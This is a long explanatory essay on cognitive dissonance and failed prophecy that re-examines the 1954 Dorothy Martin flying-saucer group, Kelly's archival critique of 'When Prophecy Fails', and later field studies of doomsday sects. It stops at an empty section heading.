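# What happens to believers when a prophecy fails, and whether it tells us anything about forecasters of AI catastrophe

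## The theory of failed prophecy and what has to be measured

A prophecy fails when somebody predicts an event for a certain date, most famously the end of the world, and the date passes without it. Some believers then drop the prediction. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter (1956) described another reaction in *When Prophecy Fails*. They wrote that a man who believes something with his whole heart, has taken irreversible steps because of it, and then meets undeniable evidence that he is wrong will frequently come away "even more convinced of the truth of his beliefs than ever before". He may also start trying to convert other people.

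The three psychologists tried to explain why people might believe a prophecy more strongly after it fails. They based their explanation partly on a small flying-saucer group that expected a great flood in December 1954. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) traces how scholars of new religions and early Christianity adopted this explanation, and uses archival papers to dispute what the psychologists reported about the group. The explanation now also appears in arguments about people who forecast catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), whom critics sometimes compare to a sect that keeps changing the date of its prophecy.

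Most of the groups in this literature are millenarian, meaning that they expect an imminent and total transformation of the world, often preceded by a catastrophe. The *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*, in *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, quotes the historian Norman Cohn's definition, in which believers expect a salvation that will come soon and suddenly, that they will enjoy as a group on this earth, and that will change life completely. Later scholars loosened this definition. Catherine Wessinger's version, as CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) reports, allows for salvation in heaven as well as on earth and includes "secular" cases such as movements that expect extraterrestrials to intervene.

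A disconfirmation is an event, or the absence of one, that shows a specific prediction to be false. An uneventful Friday disconfirms the claim that the world will end on Friday, but not the broader claim that the world will end.

### Dissonance as a drive

The explanation rests on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict, and which they try to reduce. Festinger (1962) illustrated the idea in *Cognitive Dissonance*, an article for *Scientific American*, with a man who stands unprotected in the rain and expects to get wet. If the man stays dry, he has two pieces of information that do not fit together, and Festinger called the relation between them dissonant. Such information may concern the man's opinions, his feelings, his behavior or the world around him. Textbook authors still define dissonance in much the same way. Buttlar, Solovjeva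 and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, say that two items clash when both bear on the same matter and the opposite of one follows from the other.

Festinger compared the discomfort of dissonance to hunger. Just as hunger drives a person to eat, dissonance drives him to change his opinions or behavior, or even to distort what he perceives, until they fit together better. But Festinger noted that people can nearly always find something to eat, while they may be unable to change the opinion or act that causes the dissonance, which can then last a long time.

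Take a woman who gave up her job because the world was going to end on Friday. On Saturday she cannot get the job back, and she cannot make Friday's disaster have happened. She could drop the belief, but then she gave up her job for nothing, which is a fresh source of discomfort. What remains is to keep the belief and surround it with new thoughts that agree with it. In Festinger's theory this works because the amount of dissonance around a belief depends on a proportion:

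dissonance = importance of the items that clash with the belief ÷ importance of all the items that bear on it

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Friday's failure weighs 6 in her mind and everything that supports the belief weighs 4. The proportion is 6 out of 10, or 0.6. If she then hears an explanation of the delay and finds that her friends accept it, and these together weigh 5, the proportion falls to 6 out of 15, or 0.4. She can therefore feel better without denying that nothing happened on Friday.

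### The five conditions

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter did not expect this to happen to everyone whose prediction fails. They expected new fervor only where five conditions hold.

1. The person must hold the belief with deep conviction, and it must bear on how he behaves. Somebody who half expected the flood has little to explain when the streets stay dry.
2. He must have committed himself by an important action that is difficult to undo. The harder it is to undo, the more he loses by admitting that he was wrong.
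3. The belief must be specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it. A prophecy of "great changes" can survive any calendar.
4. The refuting evidence must actually arrive, and the believer must recognize it. Without that recognition he holds no clashing items, and there is nothing to reduce.
5. He must have the support of other believers. The three authors thought it unlikely that one isolated person could withstand evidence of this kind.

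Conviction and commitment make a belief hard to give up, while the plain failure of a specific prediction presses the believer to give it up. If either pressure were weak, the discomfort would soon end, so the theory applies to people who feel both strongly. Whether they keep believing depends on the people around them, because people largely decide what a failed prediction means by talking to each other. When a predicted flood doesn't come, a believer among fellow believers hears all day that it was a test or a postponement, while a believer on his own hears from his neighbors that he was a fool. A shorter list later in the same book specifies that social support must be available after the disconfirmation.

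Proselytizing, the effort to win new believers, follows from the same reasoning. Each convert's agreement is one more thing that supports the belief, so a smaller proportion of what the believer knows conflicts with it. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, quotes the book's summary of this thought, that if more people can be brought to accept the belief, "then clearly, it must, after all, be correct".

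*When Prophecy Fails* states its prediction in two ways. The opening page describes a believer who ends up "even more convinced". This is belief intensification, popularly called doubling down, which means a rise in one person's conviction after the belief has failed. The fifth condition makes a weaker claim about conviction. It says that, given support, we should expect "the belief to be maintained" and the believers to try to persuade outsiders. A group whose members recruited harder but believed exactly as much as before would fit the second version but not the first. Later researchers mostly tested the prediction about recruiting. Jon Stone objects in *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) that scholars came to treat the whole theory as true if, and only if, believers proselytize after a failure.

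Two of the conditions are also hard to check. One is that members recognize the failure. Melton argues that for members "prophecy seldom fails", because they soon decide that it was fulfilled invisibly or in a spiritual sense, a claim known as spiritualization. Members who recognized the failure before spiritualizing it behaved as the theory predicts, but if they never recognized it, the theory doesn't apply and the case is not evidence either way. A researcher who arrives a month later may be unable to tell which happened.

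The other condition that is awkward to test is social support. When a group falls apart after the predicted date, a defender of the theory can always reply that its support must have been too weak, but then the only evidence of weak support is that the group fell apart. To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher has to record how often members see each other, and whom else they rely on, separately from what they believe.

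### Five outcomes

A group can survive a failed prophecy without its believers doubling down, but writers often mention the two together as if one implied the other. At least five different things can happen after the predicted date passes, and each has to be measured separately.

The first thing to measure is an individual's belief in the failed prediction, since the theory is about what individuals believe. This is difficult because nobody can hold the original belief once the predicted date has passed. A believer can still hold that the world will end next month, that it ended in some spiritual sense, or that the date was wrong. An interviewer who asks only "do you still believe?" will get a yes from people who mean very different things.

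Belief in the wider worldview is a separate matter. Melton's main complaint about the 1956 book is that it treats such movements as organized around a prediction. In his view, the prediction is only one of several things that sustain a movement, along with a large body of doctrine, ritual and friendship. He describes the Universal Link, a loose network of spiritual groups in Europe and America that grew out of the visions of an Englishman, Richard Grave. A bearded, Christlike figure who appeared to Grave several times had promised to reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Nothing visible occurred. A year later, one member in Michigan wrote of a "great Cosmic outpouring of spiritual energies" over the past twelve months, and her cosmology was intact. But Melton relies here on what a few prominent members said or published, so the case shows that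 spiritualization was available to members, but not how many ordinary members accepted it.

Membership refers to who stays in the group and who leaves. Defection means leaving for any reason, whether or not it is related to the prophecy. Some people stay without believing, for the sake of a marriage or companionship, and others leave while still believing.

Proselytizing has to be measured by effort, since a group may try hard and win nobody. Measuring an increase also requires a baseline, because ten interviews after the predicted date are an increase only if the group gave fewer before. Whether the 1954 group increased its efforts is one of the points in dispute.

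The organization may survive or dissolve regardless of what its individual members do. Melton observes that even thoughtful leaders may leave while the group carries on. Survival is harder to score after a schism, in which one group splits into two or more that each claim to continue it, because the original group has ended but its successors remain. Survival is the easiest outcome to find in old records and the easiest to overestimate. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging from groups that lasted because nobody studied those that dissolved.

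An invented case shows how much these outcomes can differ within one group. Forty people meet in a rented hall and believe that the sun is a conscious being. Their teacher announces that it will scorch the earth on 1 June, but the day is mild. By August no one in the hall defends the prediction or wants a new date, though everyone there still thinks the sun is conscious. Half the members have left. The other half proselytize more, handing out twice as many leaflets as they did in spring, and the organization survives, with its rent paid up to Christmas. An observer could report either that the group had doubled down or that it had collapsed, depending on whether they counted leaflets or members.

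In a survey in May, each member rated their belief in a conscious sun from 0 to 10. Twenty answered 9 and twenty answered 5, for an average of 7. The twenty who answered 5 are the ones who left. Those who stayed have each slipped from 9 to 8, so the average among members has risen from 7 to 8 although nobody believes more than before. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average belief caused by people leaving or joining rather than by anyone changing their mind. Anyone who surveys only the remaining members will mistake it for belief intensification.

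A real group can stop proselytizing after a failed prophecy and still survive. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, followed a small Baha'i sect in Montana whose members went into fallout shelters on 29 April 1980 to wait for nuclear war. They judged that the sect clearly met all five conditions. Afterwards the members stopped proselytizing altogether, and attendance at meetings fell sharply. Yet nobody defected for six months, and those who stayed kept their faith by calling the failure a test. The sect's branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded, but the sect itself was still meeting in 1996. Kelly lists this among the studies that failed to reproduce the 1956 result, which is right for proselytizing, but someone measuring whether groups survive could count it as one that did reproduce it.

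### What a study would need

To study these outcomes, some researchers join a group and observe it, openly or in disguise. Others read the records of movements whose dates passed long ago, or tally the fates of groups across many published cases. Others run experiments in which volunteers see evidence against something they believe, or interview people who left and people who stayed and read their online posts. The choice of method has often depended on luck. *When Prophecy Fails* explains in its foreword that the researchers relied mainly on historical records until they happened to find an active group whose date had not yet arrived.

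An ideal study would begin well before the predicted date. Researchers would ask members in private how sure they were of the prediction and of the wider doctrine, and would record how much time each spent recruiting. They would ask the same questions again a week, a month and a year after the failure. They would need a full membership list so that they could also find and question the people who left; without one, they could not rule out a composition effect. They would also need a comparison group, such as a similar movement that had set no date, because small movements often lose members and close down. Kelly cites the historian Greg Eghigian's finding that some local flying-saucer groups lasted no more than a few months. If that is the usual lifespan, a group that dissolves in the month after its prophecy fails might have dissolved anyway.

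Balch and colleagues came closer to the first of these requirements than most. Balch observed the Montana sect for eight months before and after the 1980 date, and he and two students spent that night in three of the shelters. But they studied only one sect and called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

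## Covert observation of the 1954 flying-saucer group

The flying-saucer study met one of those requirements, because its observers joined the group before the predicted date. WWRN's *The Christmas the Aliens Didn’t Come* dates their first visits to October 1954, about two months before the predicted flood. The observers posed as believers and kept notes. Many of those notes were in a sealed box of Festinger's papers until recently, so readers can now compare them with what Festinger, Riecken and Schachter published.

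### The published story

Dorothy Martin, whom the 1956 book calls Marian Keech, was a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago. She practiced automatic writing, in which a spirit or some other being supposedly guides the writer's hand. Clark (2000) describes how she moved from Theosophy, an older occult movement, to an interest in flying saucers, in *Extraordinary Encounters*, an encyclopedia of reported meetings with otherworldly beings. In April 1954 she began writing down messages from Sananda, who said he came from the planet Clarion and had been Jesus in an earlier life.

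Martin's chief followers were Charles and Lillian Laughead, a married couple from East Lansing, Michigan. They had worked in Egypt as Protestant medical missionaries before they took up the occult. Charles was now a doctor in the health service at Michigan State College and also led a discussion group. The couple met Martin in June 1954 and passed her messages to their own circle, so she had followers in two states.

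The first prediction failed on 1 August, when Martin, the Laugheads and nine others went to a military base near Chicago expecting a saucer to land at noon, and none did. The next day Martin wrote down a message from Sananda, who said he was the stranger they had seen walking past while they waited. He also warned that a great wave from Lake Michigan would soon cover Chicago. At the end of August, Martin and the Laugheads sent an open letter to editors and publishers, with a handwritten note that gave 20 December as the day of evacuation. A second mailing gave dawn on 21 December as the time of the wave.

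In November the college asked Laughead to resign after students complained that he was pressing his beliefs on them. He and Lillian moved into Martin's house. By mid-December newspapers around the country were making fun of the group, and its members turned most reporters away. They learned a password for boarding the saucers, prepared a stamped envelope as a passport and removed all the metal from their clothes. Several times Martin sent them hurrying into the backyard to meet a saucer, but none came. On the morning of December 20 they received a new message that they would board just after midnight.

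Midnight passed, and before dawn on the 21st Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Writers on the case call this the Christmas message. It is an account, meaning an explanation meant to make a past failure acceptable. Martin suggested sharing it with the press, and Laughead telephoned reporters and wire services. Two days later another message told the members to sing carols outside the house on Christmas Eve, invite the public and expect a saucer. The singing nearly caused a riot. The police drew up a warrant against Martin and Laughead. According to Chicago magazine, one of the charges was that neighborhood children had slept badly after Martin talked to them about space travel. Martin also faced a psychiatric examination. Early in January 1955 she flew to Arizona under an assumed name, and the group scattered.

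Festinger, Riecken and Schachter concluded that the committed members kept their belief and proselytized harder than before. In a passage Kelly quotes, they wrote that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting". They blamed the group's end on its legal troubles.

They also sorted the 33 people who attended the East Lansing meetings by commitment. They judged 8 to be heavily committed and 7 somewhat doubtful. The other 18 could hardly count as members, and some of them believed almost nothing. Only about a quarter of the group came near the commitment that the theory requires.

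The book's main comparison is between the believers who waited together in Oak Park and the East Lansing members, many of them students, who had gone home for Christmas and were away from other believers on the predicted date. Those who waited together mostly kept their belief, and most of those who were alone lost it or doubted more. The three psychologists took this as support for their fifth condition, that a believer needs other believers. But the Oak Park group also included the researchers, and nobody had assigned people to one place or the other. The people who traveled to Oak Park had generally given up the most for the prophecy, and they might have held on longer in any company.

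### Recruiting before the flood date

For their baseline, the three psychologists described a short burst of proselytizing in August and September, with two press releases and a few talks, followed by a period of secrecy. Kelly checked this account against the observers' notes and the flying-saucer magazines of the time.

According to the book, none of the fifty or more people who received Laughead's August letter published it. But Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse*, a flying-saucer magazine, along with an announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. A second letter followed in October. Since April, Martin's messages from space had included instructions to spread the news, and in others Lillian Laughead was given the job of mailing copies to every saucer club she could reach. Observers recorded that Martin had annoyed the police and local parents by teaching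 schoolchildren, and that she saw it as her job to gather followers until the cataclysm.

Kelly also compares two visits that the book describes. In early December a man came to the door selling cemetery plots, and Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prediction to him. On 18 December an Air Force sergeant came, and Martin lectured him for more than an hour and a half. Festinger and his colleagues placed the first visit in the period of little proselytizing but used the second to illustrate how hard the group was working to convert people.

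Some of Kelly's most vivid evidence dates from the last few days before the predicted flood. On 18 December Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing", which he attributed to the newspaper publicity, and on the 19th the observers saw Martin handing callers over to her lieutenants. By then the saucers had already missed one pickup, so a defender of the book could say the members were reacting to a failure. But if every missed saucer counts as a disconfirmation, the August letter also came after one, and only the months before August can serve as the baseline. In May Laughead was already writing in *Roundhouse* about a mass landing that summer and passing on an instruction to gather people as often as possible.

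Kelly has therefore shown that the group was recruiting well before any prediction failed, but not that it recruited at the same rate afterward, because nobody counted the conversations or the hours. In both versions, the members went from refusing interviews to asking for them. Kelly suggests that they had been too busy preparing to leave the planet, and that they wanted to answer the mockery once they were staying. Marsh Ray, a paid observer who first visited on Christmas Day, found no recruiting, so if proselytizing did increase, the increase lasted about four days.

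### Brother Henry

In the book, the three authors presented themselves as observers who tried to influence the group as little as possible, but the notes describe greater involvement. Doris Bosted, a paid observer, attended a meeting in November at which everyone sat meditating until Henry Riecken of Minneapolis, one of the three, arrived. Martin introduced him as Brother Henry, a title she gave nobody else that evening, and asked if he had a message for them. In early December Riecken told one member that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods. He later wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. A channeled message of 19 December appears to name him the favorite son of God, though Kelly relied on ChatGPT to read the faded handwriting.

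Riecken's rank mattered on the night of 20 December. When no saucer came, Martin first offered a message that satisfied nobody. Riecken mocked it, pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out of the house. Charles Laughead followed him. Indoors, Martin wept and warned that dark forces were trying to break up the group. Outside, Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling to believe and asked for his help. Laughead replied at length that he had given up just about everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken thanked him, went back in looking ecstatic and told Martin that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that she brightened and started writing, and she produced the Christmas message.

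Laughead's speech closely matches the theory, since he sounds like a man who has given up too much to admit a mistake, and Riecken took it as confirmation. But Laughead was comforting someone who had just begged him for reassurance, and people often sound surer than they are when they reassure others. The speech is therefore weak evidence of how strongly he believed, and it gives no reason to think his belief had grown since the day before.

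Kelly argues that Riecken also drove Martin to write the Christmas message. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Martin had explained away the missed landing in August within a day, before the researchers met her, and she had already tried one explanation that night. Clark, who drew partly on the 1956 book, adds that somebody in the group suggested that their good work had prevented the flood, and that Sananda's message then confirmed it. According to Kelly's summary, Riecken admitted that he "precipitated" the climactic events of the study, but in the note Kelly quotes, Riecken used the word only for a scene inside the house after he had left. Still, the group revered Riecken, and he attacked its explanation and then declared his faith restored during the hours the study was meant to observe, so nobody can now say what Martin would have written without him.

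### The observers as members

Other observers gave the group reasons to believe. Elizabeth Williams introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. She repeated it to other members and emphasized the flood more once she saw how much it impressed them. Martin told visitors the story of Williams and a second observer, Frank Nall, in detail, and Bosted thought Martin took the two observers' arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams also performed automatic writing for a woman in the East Lansing group and passed off her own words as messages from space.

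The members were ready to find meaning in almost any stranger. Neuroskeptic's *When Prophecy Failed* retells an episode from the book in which schoolboys phoned to say they had a flood in their bathroom, and the believers went to see it. When Ray came on Christmas Day, they examined what he said for signs that he was from space, and Martin told him that his visit had made it their happiest Christmas.

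As many as five observers were present at a time among about a dozen core members, according to *Prophecy Fails* (Rogerson, 2013), a review of Timothy Jenkins's re-examination of the case, *Of Flying Saucers and Social Scientists*. The observers made up 29 percent of the people present if the dozen excludes them, or 42 percent if it includes them. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* puts their share at a third. Jenkins argued that they significantly affected how the group behaved. The researchers were therefore providing some of the social support whose effects they had come to study.

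Jenkins also suggested that Laughead's dismissal from the college may have radicalized the group. If so, the members were already reacting to the dismissal when the saucers failed to come, and an observer would struggle to separate the effects of the two events.

The observers also interfered with the people around the group. Before the flood date, Laughead's sister worried that her brother's children would be neglected, and a clinical psychologist from the college came to the house to check on them. Williams, who was helping to look after the children, revealed that she was a covert researcher and told the psychologist that the inquiry should stop. An administrator who knew about the study then had the inquiry dropped. After the date passed, the Laugheads' eldest daughter wanted to fetch her parents from Chicago, and Williams and Nall invoked Sananda to keep her in Michigan. A comparison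 between believers who are together and believers who are alone loses much of its value when the investigators influence where people go.

Readers of the book could not have known most of this. The science blogger Neuroskeptic was unconvinced by the book's conclusions and uneasy about its ethics, but still thought the observers had taken great care not to encourage anyone's beliefs, apart from the lies they told to get into the group.

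The most damaging discrepancy concerns a box of Martin's sealed prophecies. In the book, a believer called Mark has the box and wants to retrieve some of his own papers, but will not break the seal. Festinger and his colleagues cited this as an example of belief surviving disconfirmation. In notes from January 1955, Riecken gets access to the box by posing as an "earthly verifier" for the Space Brothers, ties it up with a magical seal of his own and gives it to Don Salzman, a paid observer. Unless the box changed hands again, one of the two versions is false. Kelly concludes that the authors deliberately misled their readers. Researchers seeing what they expected to see could also explain much of his other evidence, but not the discrepancy over the box.

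### What Martin took back

In 1955 Martin told *The Saucerian*, a flying-saucer magazine, that she had not really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically. Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps the believers' spirits had been lifted instead. *When Prophecy Fails*, published the following year, nevertheless presented Martin as completely committed. Within two years of the failed prophecy, she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Her later followers published twenty-four volumes of her teachings, and Kelly reports that none defends the 1954 prediction or the Christmas message.

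Kelly's statement that Martin recanted oversimplifies what she and Laughead told the magazine. A believer who says that spirits rose when bodies did not has spiritualized the prophecy, which is the response Melton considers normal in such groups. The Debrief also described Martin's retreat as less clear-cut than an admission of error. Kelly acknowledges that he found no record of a formal recantation by the Laugheads.

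Martin also kept expecting disasters. According to Clark, Martin and George Hunt Williamson, another channeler, received new prophecies of an imminent apocalypse and moved to Peru with a small group of followers. The Laugheads sent out bulletins from California with transcripts of the messages, which warned of cataclysms that would raise Atlantis from the sea. Three decades after the predicted Chicago flood did not happen, Melton opened his article with a warning of winds, fires and raging floods that he credited to "Mrs. Keech, 1985".

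None of this contradicts Kelly's narrower claim that Martin and the Laugheads did not keep promoting the December 1954 prophecy or the story of its cancellation. But his claim that all three abandoned any efforts at proselytizing goes too far, because by his own description Martin gained new followers and the Laugheads continued to promote belief in aliens and psychic messages.

The Laugheads also waited for a saucer on a particular date in May 1955, five months after the first disappointment. Kelly discounts this because the prediction came from Neva Dell Hunter, a rival medium in the Detroit area, and not from Martin. He is right to discount it as evidence that they still believed Martin's prophecy, but it suggests that the failure had not made them wary of dated predictions in general.

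It is harder to tell how long anyone believed the Christmas message. Kelly allows that belief may have lasted up to several days. According to Ray's reports, Martin was by then hiding in a house in Winnetka, Illinois, and still insisted that spacemen had stood unseen among the Christmas Eve crowd. The book also cites a member called Edna, who was writing to Martin for new messages in January, though Kelly objects that her letters prove interest, not belief. The closing interviews do not settle the matter either, because Riecken conducted them as the earthly verifier. Members took him for an emissary of the Space Brothers, so those who had begun to doubt had good reason not to tell him.

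### Festinger's second version

Another problem is visible in the published work. In 1957 Festinger retold the story in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, where he now described a group of twenty-five to thirty people who "believed completely" in the messages. He wrote that skepticism was rare and confined to people who had not joined by choice, such as a leader's teenage daughter. In his account, the group's conviction did not waver after the prophecy failed, at least on the surface.

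This is hard to reconcile with the earlier book, in which 18 of the 33 people at the East Lansing meetings barely count as members and several people leave during the final days. The 33 covered only one of the two circles, so Festinger may have had different people in mind in 1957. But the people who leave in the book include some who were waiting at Martin's house, and he omitted them too. A reader of only the 1957 version would think a whole group of firm believers went through the disconfirmation together, whereas the earlier book describes a handful of them surrounded by doubters, visitors and researchers.

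### Replies to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly had focused too narrowly on proselytizing and should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads grew more committed to their UFO beliefs despite the failed prophecy. Gulyas accepted that the researchers had acted unethically but did not think this undermined the idea of cognitive dissonance.

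Gulyas is talking about the believers' wider worldview, which Kelly deliberately excludes because Festinger and his colleagues did the same with their historical examples. They counted the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, as refuted about the date and not about Christianity. By the same rule, believing in aliens after 1954 should not count as believing in the flood. This is a fair way to test the book on its own terms, but it leaves out the outcome many people would find most interesting. Martin lost her home and her group over a false prophecy, then devoted the rest of her life to messages from the same source. Her move to Peru shows commitment, but it does not necessarily show that her belief deepened. She had been receiving up to ten messages a day before the flood date, so she may have had little room to believe more.

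Eddie Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who studies dissonance, and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended the theory in a March 2026 post, *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*. They were responding to a magazine article that had used the 1954 case against the theory, partly because the group broke up. They replied that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify after a disconfirmation or stay intense forever. They noted that the 1956 book set five conditions and that people do eventually respond to reality. They described the original study as highly subjective and of a kind that psychologists now rarely use, and based their defense on the thousands of experiments that followed. They also disputed a recent multi-laboratory replication that had partly failed.

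The reply states the theory accurately, so the breakup of Martin's group does not refute dissonance theory. But the breakup still contradicts the book, which reported that the faith lasted. The reply also makes the case less useful to both sides. If belief may rise or fall after a failure, and may last for a week or a lifetime, then a few days of enthusiasm followed by silence is a weak test of the theory.

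A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection, that Kelly's critique defeats itself. On this view, Festinger's team fit their own theory better than Martin's followers did, because they made a prediction, saw it fail, and then campaigned with great success to spread the theory. Kelly comes close to the same joke when he remarks that if the theory is right, scholars may be slow to reappraise the book. But the comparison holds only if the three psychologists believed their own report, since knowingly publishing a false result is not belief intensification. Kelly says we do not know whether they believed it.

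### Who left and who stayed

The case still offers some evidence about leaving and staying, mostly in details that neither side disputes. People began to leave before 21 December. A newcomer called Manya went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first missed pickup and never came back, and others went home or broke the group's curfew before the last deadline. Kelly treats these departures as evidence against the book's main claim. But Festinger and his coauthors predicted persistence only among the heavily committed, and Manya had only just arrived, so the departures are closer to what they expected. The departures do contradict Festinger's later description of a group in which almost everyone believed.

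*When Prophecy Fails* also reports that the members who had sold possessions or lost jobs were the most faithful afterward, which Neuroskeptic considers central to the book's argument. Dissonance would explain this pattern, but so would simpler explanations. People who are surer of a prophecy give up more for it and would likely keep believing longer anyway. Some members also had little to go back to. Laughead had lost his post, he and his wife sold their house in Michigan, and a court had custody of his youngest daughter because of accusations that he was insane. He had practical reasons to stay with the few people who did not think he was mad.

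Members could also feel loyal to Martin without sharing her explanation. Ray noted that some gave money for her journey and living costs but did not mean it as a contribution to the sect. At the house in Winnetka, Martin was still talking about spacemen hidden in the crowd, but a young follower told Ray that the younger people felt let down because they had built up to "this terrific thing" and nothing had happened.

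Martin and the Laugheads stayed in the same small circle of channelers for some years, but that circle shrank too. By the summer of 1957 nearly all the pilgrims to Peru had returned to the United States. Martin stayed until 1961, because Sananda had told her to, and spent part of her small income on mailing his messages to North America, where hardly anyone answered.

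## Field studies of other groups before and after a predicted date

*Prophecy Fails Again* (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) reported on the Church of the True Word, a Pentecostal sect whose members followed a prophet called Mrs. Shepard and had expected a nuclear attack. According to *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983), 135 believers entered fallout shelters and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days, until Mrs. Shepard told them to come out.

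Hardyck and Braden relied on members' testimonies and on interviews after the event, and did not watch any of it themselves. Members said that God had been testing their faith and had used them as an example to warn an apathetic world. They still thought war was close. They made no effort to win converts, although they met reporters when they came out and had plenty of other chances.

So belief seems to have lasted without new proselytizing. Kelly cites the study as a case where the failure led to neither lasting conviction nor proselytizing, but the summary by Balch and his coauthors supports only the claim about proselytizing.

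Hardyck and Braden suggested that these believers kept quiet partly because outsiders had hardly mocked them, which gave them less reason to justify themselves. The press was generally fair to the sect, whereas pranksters and local papers had ridiculed Martin's group.

Their other reason was social support, which changes the theory more. Festinger and his coauthors thought that a believer needs some support to keep believing. Hardyck and Braden added that a lot of support may make converts unnecessary. Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that the failure weighs 6 in a believer's mind and everything supporting the belief weighs 4. A convert who adds 1 to the supporting side lowers the dissonance from 0.60 to about 0.55. If a close congregation has already raised that side to 24, the dissonance is only 0.20, and the same convert lowers it by less than 0.01.

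This explanation is plausible, but Hardyck and Braden thought of it after they had seen the result. It also lets defenders of the theory, who could already blame a collapse on weak support, explain away a lack of recruiting by pointing to strong support.

Balch and colleagues also doubted the evidence that belief had lasted. They argued that members of unusual religions often hide their feelings from outsiders, and that people reinterpret events when they look back. In their fieldwork they had met many members whose memories of a failed date did not match what observers had seen. Nearly a quarter of Mrs. Shepard's followers had left the shelters early, so a researcher who questioned only those who stayed would miss the people most likely to have doubts.

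### The sect in Montana

These doubts come from fieldwork on the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant (BUPC), the Montana sect that expected nuclear war in April 1980. The sect broke away from the Baha'i Faith, a religion that began in nineteenth-century Persia and disavows any connection with the sect. Its founder, Leland Jensen, was a Missoula chiropractor whom the mainstream Baha'is had expelled in 1960 for siding with a rival leader. In 1969 a court convicted him of sexually molesting a fifteen-year-old patient. In prison he came to believe that he was the Joshua of the Book of Zechariah, who would establish God's kingdom after a nuclear war. He made his first converts among the inmates and founded the sect after his parole in 1973.

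Balch and colleagues drew on four studies by researchers who took part in the group's life while observing it. Balch was there for the 1980 date. The researchers had the leader's permission that year, unlike the observers in Martin's house. Barbara Mahnke spent eight months with the group in 1986, John Domitrovich took part from 1990 to 1995, and Vanessa Morrison observed it for almost a year in 1995 and 1996.

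Across the four studies, Balch's team conducted 47 formal interviews with members and questioned several people who had left. The team had already reported interviews with 41 followers by 1983. If the two counts overlap, as seems likely, most of the formal interviews date from 1980, and the evidence for later years is mainly what observers saw and overheard.

Between 1980 and 1995 the sect's leaders set twenty dates for Armageddon or for smaller disasters leading up to it. Jensen made two of the predictions. Neal Chase, a follower skilled at combining Jensen's teachings with other prophecies, made the other eighteen in the 1990s with Jensen's approval. These twenty do not include the fallback dates that Jensen tried in May 1980.

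### The shelters in 1980

Jensen announced that the bombs would fall at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him, and many ran up bills they later had trouble paying. During the last month they worked in his print shop until two or three in the morning, trying to finish 10,000 copies of his latest book.

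Members had also recruited hard. They invited friends and relatives to introductory evenings called firesides, practiced public speaking and compiled a manual on how to teach the faith. They taught less in the last two months, when they were busy building shelters. The researchers arrived only about a month before the date, so their account of the sect at its most active must come largely from what members told them.

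In the shared shelter in Missoula, people were tense for much of the day, but nobody remarked on it when 5:55 passed. The door was not yet securely in place, so many people were able to slip out quietly. Around 8:30 a large group, including Balch, went to a nearby restaurant and ate mostly in silence, and nobody mentioned the bombs. After midnight the shelter manager casually asked a few people what they thought had happened, but they had little to say. The lights were out by one o'clock.

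Jensen moved the predicted war to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May. He later admitted he had been "grasping at straws". Most members told the researchers they did not believe in the 7 May date, and the shared shelter was almost empty that day. Some who had once seemed firm believers now insisted that they had always been skeptical. Members quarreled over borrowed tools and open doors, and two people on the shelter committee had a brief fight.

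On 16 May the Missoula group finally met again. Jensen told his followers that the war would not begin until they had recruited the 144,000 people mentioned in the Book of Revelation. He had brought a box of his books for them to hand out around town and urged them to "Teach as you never have before!" Nobody took any. Members stopped holding firesides and taught hardly anyone that summer.

About 80 people had come to the group's feast on the eve of the expected war. Thirty-six followers came on 16 May, and only eleven people came on 27 September. The fall in attendance overstates the loss of faith, because some of the 80 were friends and relatives who knew little about Jensen, and some members had moved away or were worn out. Balch and colleagues counted people as defectors only if they no longer believed that Jensen was the figure promised in Zechariah. Six months after the date, they found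 four defectors in Missoula, and three of them had been central to the group.

The 1997 statement by Balch and colleagues that nobody defected for six months can be true only of Missoula. The 1983 article, written much closer to the events, reports that the whole Arkansas group defected, and that by the end of the summer perhaps three believers remained in Colorado and two in Wyoming, where there had once been about fifteen. The researchers had only eight interviews from these branches and warned that the exact numbers were uncertain, but they had no doubt that membership had fallen.

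The members who stayed in Missoula talked less about Jensen's predictions and more about living by Baha'i principles. One woman said they had been "too caught up in the physical" and had not been spiritually ready for a war. Her answer fits Melton's argument that a prediction is only one of several things that sustain a group. What happened in Missoula is harder to reconcile with his claim that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups.

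Teaching had gradually resumed by 1982. Much of the new enthusiasm came from people who had joined after the prophecy failed and had never sat in the shelters. They were generally keener to teach than those who had joined before the failure, so a visitor that year might have mistaken the change in membership for greater zeal among the earlier believers.

### The first hours after a failure

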